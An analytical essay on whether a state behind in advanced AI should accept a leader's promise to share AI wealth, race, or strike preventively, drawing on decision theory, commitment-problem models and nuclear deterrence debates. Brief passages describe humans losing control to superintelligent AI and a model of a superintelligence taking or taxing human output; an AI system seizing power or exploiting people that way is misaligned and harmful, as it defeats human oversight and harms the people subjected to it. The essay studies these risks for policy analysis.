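# Doubtful promises to share the benefits of AI, and the worst-case argument for racing or striking first

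## The offer of a guaranteed share and the rule that favours accepting it

Advanced artificial intelligence could make the country or company that leads in it far richer and more powerful than its rivals. While a party that is behind can still affect the outcome, it has to choose whether to hold back in return for a share of the wealth that AI creates, try to catch up, or try to stop the leader by force. The choice is hard partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely each option's possible outcomes are. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, includes a well-known cautious rule for such cases, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. At first sight, this rule favours taking the share.

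Here, the leader is the party ahead in advanced AI, and the follower is the party that must decide whether to accept the leader's promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how this situation could arise between states. They take the United States as the possible leader, since it has several advantages in AI development and a small early lead could grow into a much larger one. At the extreme, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. But a rival government may act on the fear alone, and it might accept some risk of nuclear war if it expects to lose its independence otherwise. Having a private company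 as the leader would not help much. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Settle, race or attack

The follower can settle by holding back in return for the leader's promise of a share of AI-created wealth. It can race by putting its resources into overtaking the leader, or at least arriving at about the same time. Or it can attack the leader's AI programme with force or sabotage.

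Racing, sabotage and attack are preventive when the follower undertakes them to stop a rival from gaining power later and no attack by that rival is imminent. Pre-emptive action is a strike against an enemy whose own attack is under way or imminent. Israel's 1967 strike on the Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the textbook example of pre-emption. Its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility was preventive, because Israel feared what Iraq might do some day but faced no immediate assault. Pre-emption is fairly uncontroversial, but a preventive war is a war of choice and needs some other justification. An appeal to the worst case is one candidate.

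Researchers take the possibility seriously but disagree on how likely it is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of such AI or to deny them to a rival. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the sceptical end of the debate. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a game. Its simplest version is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither defected. Cooperation yields the highest economic growth in that model, but the two sides still end up sabotaging each other.

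### Why a share could be nearly as good as the whole

The case for accepting a guaranteed share starts from how much the share would be worth to the person receiving it. Economists use a number called utility to measure how good an outcome is for the person choosing. They usually assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. In a common model, utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 dollars then adds as much utility as going from 100 million to 200 million, whereas a linear measure would give the larger step a thousand times as much weight.

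Eric Drexler applied this idea to AI in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, and set it out more fully in an essay of the same title in August 2024. Suppose that two parties each hold half of a fixed stock of resources. Whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by 50 per cent, both can gain, but they still have a lot to fight over, because if one takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other drops from half of the original stock to 15 per cent of it. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10 per cent of the new total has 200 times what it started with.

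Drexler makes the point mainly with diagrams, but it can also be put in numbers by assuming logarithmic utility. The table shows a party's gain over its present half as a percentage of what it would gain by taking everything.

| Share of the new total | Stock grows by 50 per cent | Stock grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | a loss | 70 |
| 50 per cent | 37 | 91 |
| 90 per cent | 90 | 99 |
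| 100 per cent | 100 | 100 |

These percentages can be read as odds. Suppose a party can either take half of the thousandfold total for certain or gamble on getting all of it, keeping only its present holdings if it loses. With logarithmic utility, it should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 91 per cent. If the total grew by only 50 per cent, a chance above 37 per cent would be enough. Drexler adds that grabbing provokes resistance, and argues that once a party allows for the risk of conflict, its expected gain from trying to take everything is negative.

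The conclusion depends on treating the whole expansion as a single decision, seen from today. Moving from half to the whole is one doubling, and under logarithmic utility a doubling is worth as much after thousandfold growth as before it. It looks small only when compared with the ten or so doublings that the party with half has already received. Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions would be a different problem. A party that faced the choice again at each stage of growth could be tempted to double its holdings every time. In Drexler's view, though, the logarithmic formula if anything understates the appeal of a share, since most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall.

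The argument also needs AI to bring a thousandfold expansion within the period for which decision-makers plan. At the historical growth rate that Drexler cites, about 3.5 per cent a year, such an expansion takes roughly two centuries, and no government bargains over gains that distant.

States also want things other than resources. Drexler grants that a desire for power over others remains a problem however large the total supply of resources becomes, and that relative status still has some appeal. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." A follower may be content with its share and still worry about what the leader could do to it.

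### Risk and ambiguity

In the same essay, Drexler gives a further reason not to bet on winning an AI race, which is that nobody can justifiably be confident of victory. Nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret, how good the intelligence reports are, or how a conflict between AI systems would go. The odds of winning are therefore unknown, unlike those of a coin toss.

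Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, showed the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and wins 100 dollars if it is the winning colour. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour won. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. People who prefer the known urn when red wins seem to think red is less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown one. If they also prefer it when black wins, they seem to think the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. Many of these people, including some eminent decision theorists, kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict.

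The known urn is a case of risk, where the probabilities are available, while the unknown urn is a case of ambiguity, where the evidence narrows the probability only to a range. Ellsberg traced ambiguity to the amount, type and reliability of the information, and to how far the sources agree, so a question can be as ambiguous with a lot of conflicting evidence as with none. His examples of things likely to be ambiguous included the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A follower thinking about an AI race has to judge something close to all three at once.

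### Maxmin expected utility

The usual rule for risk is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. Under ambiguity, there is no single probability for each outcome. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed using a set of probabilities and judging each option by the least favourable one.

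In their vocabulary an act is a course of action, described by the outcome it would lead to in every possible state of the world. Write $f$ for an act, $f(s)$ for its outcome in state $s$, $u$ for utility, and $C$ for the set of probabilities that the decision-maker treats as admissible. The value of the act is

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]=\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

That is, the agent calculates each act's expected utility under every probability in $C$ and takes the lowest result as that act's worst-case value. The agent then chooses the act with the highest worst-case value.

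Suppose the prize is worth 100 and no prize is worth 0, and someone thinks that between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls in the unknown urn are red. A bet on red from that urn has a worst-case value of 40, and so does a bet on black, because as few as 40 per cent of the balls could be black. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 50, so the rule reproduces the preference that Ellsberg found. The two values of 40 come from different probabilities, because the rule finds the worst case of each option separately instead of applying one pessimistic forecast to all of them.

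Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either, since mixing is a way of hedging. Another, certainty-independence, is that a person who prefers one act to another must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third act that pays the same in every state. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for any third act, but Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for constant ones, so hedging can change a person's ranking when the third act's payoff varies.

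Their theorem leaves open where $C$ comes from. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that its size reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious the decision-maker is. A government that reports a wide range for its chances may be badly informed or just timid, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

If $C$ contains every probability, an act's lowest expected utility comes from placing all the weight on its worst outcome. The rule then becomes pure maximin, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst possible outcome of each option. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the equivalent rule for losses as a reasonable one when the experimenter has no prior probabilities or does not know them. Ellsberg observed that decision theorists usually prescribe such rules for "complete ignorance",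 which is rare. He added that pure maximin cannot explain people's choices between the urn bets, because every bet has the same worst outcome, no prize, and a person following the rule would be indifferent between them. According to the RAND summary of Ellsberg's paper, people instead act as if the worst outcomes were only somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest. Maxmin expected utility is as pessimistic as $C$ permits, which may not be very pessimistic if $C$ is narrow.

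### Thirty against ninety

To apply the rule, the follower needs a utility for each outcome. Suppose dominance, in which the follower gains the decisive lead, is worth 100, and subordination, in which it loses the power to govern itself, is worth 0. A share that the leader keeps providing is worth 90.

The two endpoints are conventions, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, because utility in this theory has no natural zero or unit. Only the 90 reflects the follower's preferences. It means that the follower would be indifferent between a kept share and a lottery with a known 90 per cent chance of dominance and a 10 per cent chance of subordination. The 90 is an assumption, chosen to be close to the 91 per cent that logarithmic utility gives for half of a thousandfold expansion. That calculation set the bad outcome at today's position, and subordination is presumably worse, so the true figure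 might be higher. It would be lower for a follower that badly wanted power over others or was offered well under half.

Suppose the follower believes that its chance of winning a race, $p$, is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and that losing means subordination. Racing then has an expected utility of $100p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$, where it is 30. A certain share is worth 90 whatever $p$ is. Maxmin expected utility therefore favours settling, by 90 to 30, and pure maximin also favours it, by 90 to 0. If a successful attack brought dominance and a failed one brought subordination, attacking could match the share only if the follower's lowest estimate of its chance of success were at least 90 per cent.

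Caution has very little effect in this example. Racing is worth at most 60, so a follower with any single probability between 0.3 and 0.6 would also settle under ordinary expected utility. The choice of rule can make a difference only when the range extends above 0.9, because below that the guaranteed 90 is worth more than racing under either rule. A follower that puts its chances between 0.7 and 0.95, with a best estimate of 0.92, would race if it went by the estimate (92 against 90) but settle if it used maxmin expected utility (70 against 90).

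The comparison assumes this certainty by treating the share as a constant act, one that pays the same in every state of the world. Every probability in $C$ gives such an act the same expected utility, so its worst-case value is the utility of its outcome. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, define one person as more ambiguity-averse than another if, whenever the less averse person prefers a constant act to one whose payoff varies, the more averse person does too. If settling is a constant act and racing is not, greater aversion to ambiguity can never count against settling.

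However, the leader has to keep paying out a share of AI wealth, and it may stop once it no longer needs the follower's cooperation. The follower therefore gets 90 from settling only if the leader keeps its promise. Otherwise it gets less, possibly much less, so a follower that considers the worst case of racing must also consider the worst case of settling.

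## Why a leader might stop keeping its promise

The follower worries that the leader will stop sharing the benefits of AI. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

### How a shift in power breaks a bargain

War is expensive, so two states in a dispute can nearly always find a way to divide what they want that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that each side hides its strength and bluffs about its willingness to fight. Another is that no court or police force can make states keep an agreement. This lack of enforcement alone can cause a war, even if each side knows the other's strength and aims exactly and those aims never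 change.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, and one of them (here, the leader) is about to become stronger. In each period the leader makes a demand, and the follower either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides the division from then on.

At first the follower is still fairly strong, so the threat of war gets it good terms. Later the leader is more likely to win a war, so the follower will accept much less rather than fight. The leader then has no reason to give it more than that, whatever it promised earlier. Both sides can foresee this, so although the leader can hand over everything there is to divide in the first period, it can't credibly promise good terms later. The follower will fight at once if that is worth more to it than one good period followed by poor terms.

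Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the leader's chance of winning a war before and after the shift, $c$ for the follower's cost of war, and $\delta$ for the value today of one unit received a period later, a number between 0 and 1. Provided that war is not so costly that the follower would later give up everything to avoid it, the follower attacks when

$$\delta w_2-w_1>c(1-\delta)^2.$$

The left-hand side measures how much the follower's position is about to worsen. When the two sides give more weight to the future, the damage from war deters the follower less, because the follower suffers that damage once but keeps the better position permanently.

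Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of preventive war, civil war and coups, and worked out the most that a rising party, here the leader, can credibly promise. Because the leader could fight at any later date, it will never settle for less than fighting would bring it, so it can credibly promise the follower only what is left over.

Suppose two sides divide wealth worth 1 a year and value each year at 90 per cent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. Fighting destroys a fifth of that, leaving 8. The leader has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. If the follower fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 8, or 4.8. Next year the leader could expect 90 per cent of 8, or 7.2, by fighting, so it would accept no less than that, leaving at most 2.8 for the follower. Even if the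 leader gives up all of this year's wealth, its offer is worth at most 1 + (0.9 × 2.8), or about 3.5, to the follower. The follower therefore fights now, although both sides would do better with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, than with a fight, worth 4.8 to the follower and 3.2 to the leader.

The size and speed of the shift both matter. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 70 per cent, the most it could credibly offer would be about 5, and the shift would no longer rule out a settlement. The same would be true if the chance rose to 90 per cent in equal steps over four years, because the follower could collect more in the meantime (up to about 5.3 in total). But with a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could take nearly everything at little cost, and its credible offer would shrink to not much more than the first year's flow. In these examples, Fearon and Powell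 both treat value as proportional to the amount received. A follower with diminishing marginal utility would be more willing to accept a modest share instead of gambling on a war.

In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy anyway once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this worry was one of several causes of the First World War, because it made German leaders more willing to run a serious risk of war.

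The Winter War of 1939 is closer to the follower's situation, because the concession itself would have shifted the balance of power. The Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A follower that holds back in AI makes a similar concession, because it gives up the leverage it needs to insist on its promised share.

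### Working backwards from the last payment

People often keep agreements without a court to enforce them because they expect to deal with each other again. That works only if the injured party can still retaliate. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who is betrayed will be dead, so neither can rely on being able to punish a betrayal, however long they expect to be neighbours.

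A follower's ability to retaliate may fade more gradually. Suppose the leader promises the follower 5 units of wealth a year forever. If the follower resumed racing in year 1, it would gain 12 units and the leader would lose somewhat more. While the follower holds back, its laboratories fall further behind, so racing would be worth 9 to it in year 2, 6 in year 3, 3 in year 4 and nothing from year 5 on. For simplicity, this example does not discount the future.

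In year 5 the follower can do nothing if the leader stops paying, so the leader stops. In year 4 both sides know this. The follower could get 3 by racing, so the leader can keep it from racing by paying 3 and has no reason to pay 5. In year 3 racing is worth 6, but the follower can expect 3 in year 4 if it waits, so 3 is again enough. The same reasoning gives 3 in years 1 and 2. The leader therefore pays 3 a year for four years instead of the promised 5 a year for ever. The total is 12, which is what racing was worth at the start.

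In general, if racing is worth $R_t$ to the follower in year $t$, the leader pays $R_t-R_{t+1}$, which is the value of the leverage that the follower loses by waiting another year. A settlement can't start if the leader can't raise the first payment, as can happen with Powell's large, rapid shift. For example, if racing were worth 12 in year 1 and nothing in year 2, the leader would have to pay all 12 in year 1. If the leader could raise only 5, the follower would race.

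The result depends on the follower losing all its leverage. If racing never became worth less than 3 to the follower, and both sides discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, the leader would keep giving the follower a small share, about 0.15 a year, indefinitely. The result also depends on both sides knowing roughly when the leverage will run out. A leader that isn't sure how secure its lead is may keep sharing as a precaution. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until the rival catches up.

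### Growing power and changing aims

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties a leader faces in making its restraint believable, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that the gains from breaking a promise grow with the leader's power, while the penalties may not. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Concern for reputation may also weaken. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments can threaten to treat a state differently in future if it breaks its word, but that matters less to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter to some degree, since a leader might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they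 doubt that it would be enough on its own to secure the promise.

A leader's good behaviour before the shift in power is weak evidence that it will keep its promise afterwards. A leader that planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than one that planned to leave them alone, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to show restraint while it waited for the shift.

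The type shift problem is that the leader's aims may change. In game theory, a player's "type" is its hidden characteristics, in this case how much it would like to exploit a decisive advantage. Signalling models normally treat type as fixed, but governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Having great power within reach could itself change those aims, and no official has ever held power on this scale, so there is no track record to consult. This is a further reason to doubt the leader's promise, separate from Fearon's argument, which assumes that motives are known and constant.

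Patell and Guest put a number on how much of this doubt a follower could tolerate. Let $q$ be the probability that the leader keeps its promise, $V$ the follower's loss if the leader exploits its advantage, and $c$ the cost to the follower of a preventive conflict. The follower refrains from conflict only if

$$1-q\le \frac{c}{V}.$$

If domination would be 20 times as bad as the conflict, a chance of betrayal above 5 per cent is too high for the follower to accept. Even a 3 per cent chance each year that the leader's government turned aggressive would add up to 26 per cent within ten years and 53 per cent within 25. However, Patell and Guest assume in their model that the conflict does a fixed amount of harm and reliably removes the danger. A follower whose attack might fail should accept a higher chance of betrayal than their formula gives.

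### How much the leader would gain by stopping

So far the leader has been willing to break its promise whenever it can get away with it. But Drexler's argument for accepting a share also applies to the leader. Suppose the leader would have a thousand times its present resources if it kept everything. With logarithmic utility, keeping half adds $\ln 500$ (about 6.2) to its utility, and taking the other half adds only $\ln 2$ (about 0.69).

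A smaller promise reduces the temptation further. The table shows how much utility the leader would gain by stopping its payments, and the smallest chance of falling back to its present resources that would deter it from stopping.

| Share promised | Gain from stopping | Chance of losing everything gained that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.15 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.11 | 1.5 per cent |
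| 50 per cent | 0.69 | 10 per cent |

A little goodwill would also help keep the leader paying. If the follower started with the same resources as the leader and would fall back to them when the payments stopped, ending an even split would lower the follower's utility by 6.2 and raise the leader's by 0.69. A leader that gave the follower's welfare an eighth of the weight it gave its own would therefore keep paying.

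These figures are reassuring only if breaking the promise would put something at risk or the leader has some goodwill. The 6.2 doesn't affect the decision if the leader keeps it either way. A purely selfish leader with a decisive strategic advantage might face no penalty, in which case a gain of 0.69, or even 0.01, is enough reason to break the promise. The temptation is also substantial in terms of resources, since a penalty would have to destroy half of everything the leader owned to cancel the gain from keeping the half it had promised to share.

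The temptation is greater for a leader that cares about more than wealth. Drexler concedes that a leader may want power and status. It may also want to spread an ideology and care mainly about how people in other countries live, which money can't always buy. Some aims can never be fully satisfied. If a leader's utility rose in direct proportion to its resources, it would gain as much from the second half of the resources as from the first, so it would break its promise unless doing so carried at least about a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

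A leader might stop sharing to protect its own security, because the share it pays could finance a new AI programme or an army in the follower's country. This may be the most awkward motive, since even a moderate leader with no use for the money could have it.

### When plunder does not pay

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, examined a more extreme imbalance of power. Thompson asks whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would take everything if it wanted something people produce (zinc, in the example) and cared nothing for their welfare. The reasoning comes from economic studies of autocrats and bandits, so much of it also applies to a dominant state.

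If people can punish theft at a cost lower than the harm the theft does them, the superintelligence trades. If they can't punish it but can move their production to a rival superintelligence, it takes only part of what they have, so as not to drive them away. If they have nowhere to go, its restraint depends on its patience. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything this year, $s$ the smaller amount it can take each year afterwards, when people have little reason to produce, and $T$ what it can collect every year by taxing them moderately. It prefers taxation when

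$$\delta(S-s)\ge S-T.$$

With $S=10$, $s=1$ and $T=4$, the leader taxes if it values a payoff next year at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff this year. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, but a government that fears a coup or defeat in the next election may not be.

Thompson also considers a superintelligence that meets people only once, so it has no future income from them to protect. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and produce more only after the superintelligence pays in advance. It will pay if it is patient enough to prefer buying goods that arrive later over leaving people alone.

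In Thompson's model, a superintelligence takes everything only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. If people can't punish it and it can take from them repeatedly, it never buys anything, because taking a moderate amount is always better for it. Thompson grants that slavery would fit the same logic, with an owner who keeps slaves healthy so that they produce more. A follower treated this way would avoid total plunder but would still be subordinate.

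The model also works only if the stronger party wants what the weaker one makes. Thompson argues that it usually would, since even a superintelligence better than people at every task would gain by leaving them the simple work and spending its own effort on something more valuable. In a settlement, though, the follower mainly sells its restraint, which loses its value once the follower can no longer catch up. The part of the model that applies best to a settlement is payment in advance. A follower that is paid before each further period of holding back relies less on the leader's later goodwill, though it still has to worry about what happens when it has no restraint left to sell.

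### What companies and governments have promised so far

In 2020 researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The idea was that companies would agree more readily before any of them expected to have to pay. The pledges that companies announced in 2026 mostly concern shares of stock rather than profits.

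The most specific promise comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, the company commits 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) puts the stake's possible value at around 70 billion dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had already pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth.

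The fund is under few legal constraints. The board can decline to make the additions, which are the part of the pledge that would grow with the company's success. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that such a company does not have to distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment, as a charitable foundation must, and can disclose less. It quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, as saying that the announcement reflects "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now. Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's governance in the following months.

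Other plans were vaguer or smaller. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, but the proposal did not commit OpenAI to contribute anything. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has separately promised 1 billion dollars to expand its grant-making. Elon Musk promised to give one share of the rocket company SpaceX to every child in America in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so they must pursue a social good as well as profit. That status doesn't set an amount they must share or entitle any particular person or country to payment.

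These are gifts to the public, mostly within the United States, and none offers a rival anything in return for holding back. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. If so, the companies would have less reason to share as they grew stronger.

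President Trump has said that the public should share in the AI boom. When Hembree (2026) surveyed plans for sharing the gains in *Who Gets the AI Money?* in June, they were still proposals. A law could bind companies more tightly than their own pledges do, but it would give a foreign follower less assurance, because the government that passed it could also repeal it. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind the next as a standard source of commitment problems.

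## How bad a broken promise could be, and how little is known about its likelihood

A leader could break its promise by paying half of what it owes or by invading. A follower could tolerate a reduced payment but may not survive an invasion, so the worst case of a settlement depends on which kinds of broken promise are possible and how likely each is.

### From a late payment to destruction

On the earlier scale, dominance scored 100, a share the leader keeps providing scored 90, and subordination scored 0. The table adds other ways a settlement could fail.

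| Outcome | What the follower still has | Assumed utility |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pays only a tenth of the share | Self-government and a hundred times its present wealth | 73 |
| Expropriation | Self-government and roughly its present wealth | 40 |
| Subordination | Its people and perhaps some wealth, but no power to govern itself | 0 |
| Destruction | Almost nothing | −100 |

The −100 means that the follower would be indifferent between certain subordination and an even chance of dominance or destruction. Both the −100 and the 40 are assumptions, and they depend on whose utility is counted. A ruler who expects to be shot after a defeat may consider subordination almost as bad as destruction, while the population may consider it much better.

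The 73 follows from logarithmic utility. If the leader promised half of a thousandfold total and pays a tenth of what it promised, the follower is still a hundred times richer than today. Since $\ln 100$ is two-thirds of $\ln 1000$, the follower gets two-thirds of the gain from 40 to 90. Late or partial payment is therefore a fairly mild failure, even when the leader withholds most of the money.

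These outcomes are easy to conflate. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone developed superintelligence, and counts either the fall of the Communist Party or the loss of China's great-power status as disempowerment. But a country can lose that status without being subordinated to another. Britain, for example, lost its empire in the twentieth century and still governs itself.

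Destruction could happen even if the leader made its promise in good faith. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, could lead people to lose control to AI systems far more intelligent than they are. A leader that lost control couldn't keep its promise, so $q$ has to allow for accidents as well as betrayal.

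### What a nuclear deterrent protects

A leader can stop sharing the benefits of AI whenever it likes, but it can subordinate the follower only by defeating or coercing it, which is very hard if the follower has nuclear weapons. Fearon, who also developed the model of preventive war, makes this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons existed, a state like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally.

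Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the United States has limited leverage over anything Russia considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's.

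By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons are much less useful for collecting a debt. A follower defending its independence probably cares more about the outcome than the leader does. A follower demanding an overdue payment would have to convince the leader that it would risk its own cities for money, which few governments would believe. So a nuclear-armed follower that loses its payments has been expropriated, but it is not subordinated as long as its deterrent works. Companies lack this protection, as do states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so for them expropriation could be a step towards subordination.

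Even a leader that could defeat a nuclear-armed follower might decide not to. Delaney calls a strategic advantage decisive if the leader would almost certainly succeed, and "overwhelming" if it would also lose almost nothing in the process. A leader with only a decisive advantage might leave the follower alone to avoid losing a few cities or a profitable trading partner.

### The dispute over a decisive strategic advantage

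People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage often base this expectation on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one more quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of only months could then be decisive, "even against nuclear deterrents". Proposed ways of gaining such an advantage include new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that would leave a rival unable to retaliate.

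A disarming first strike would have to destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos before they could fire, and missile defences would have to stop the missiles from any that survived. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the obstacle is cost rather than physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. A country leading in AI could then afford enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, enough underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

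The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs 10 million dollars and the missile it stops costs 1 million, so the side building missiles can always add more for less than the defence spends to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars while the follower still paid 1 million for a missile, the advantage would reverse, but that is a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

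Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where production, including parts and materials, makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks it could, because research and testing often make up most of the price of a specialised component.

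Fearon doubts that any leader could be confident enough to try a first strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse them. For illustration, if a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. Backups could improve those odds, but Fearon can't see how even a very advanced AI could estimate them reliably. Failure would also be catastrophic. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* points out that Russia or China could still inflict unacceptable damage with 5 per cent of its arsenal.

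The threatened state can also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, missiles that change course at random, and command systems with no connection to outside networks. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Many of these measures don't require advanced AI, though they would bring their own dangers.

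Much of the disagreement is about whether the follower could build its countermeasures in time and afford to keep building them. Pimpale expects the leader to defeat each new silo for less than the follower spends on it. Lalwani acknowledges that very fast AI progress could change the conclusion about deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether anyone would get far enough ahead. They suggest a decisive advantage may require a lead of many steps in capability, and that rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human government would have the advantage.

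Fearon's argument is strongest for a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal and several years to adapt. It is weaker for a follower that has a small arsenal or has fallen far behind while holding back.

The leader might also become dominant without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy whose growth keeps accelerating because AI lets it turn output into more labour. A country with more than half of world output could eventually produce over 99 per cent of it, but probably only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, also finds lasting economic dominance possible but not inevitable. If Fearon is right, even that much wealth wouldn't let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed follower, but the leader could much more easily cut off payments to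 the follower.

### Why the probability is ambiguous

The evidence supports very different values of $q$, so the follower faces an ambiguous risk. If it knew the leader would keep its promise 20 per cent of the time, the risk would be bad but not ambiguous.

No state has ever held the kind of advantage in question. The closest precedent is probably the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to conquer the world. That is some evidence of restraint, but the United States had only a small stock of bombs, the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and the monopoly was short. A leader with a lasting decisive advantage would have fewer reasons to hold back. Its aims could also change, as in the type shift problem.

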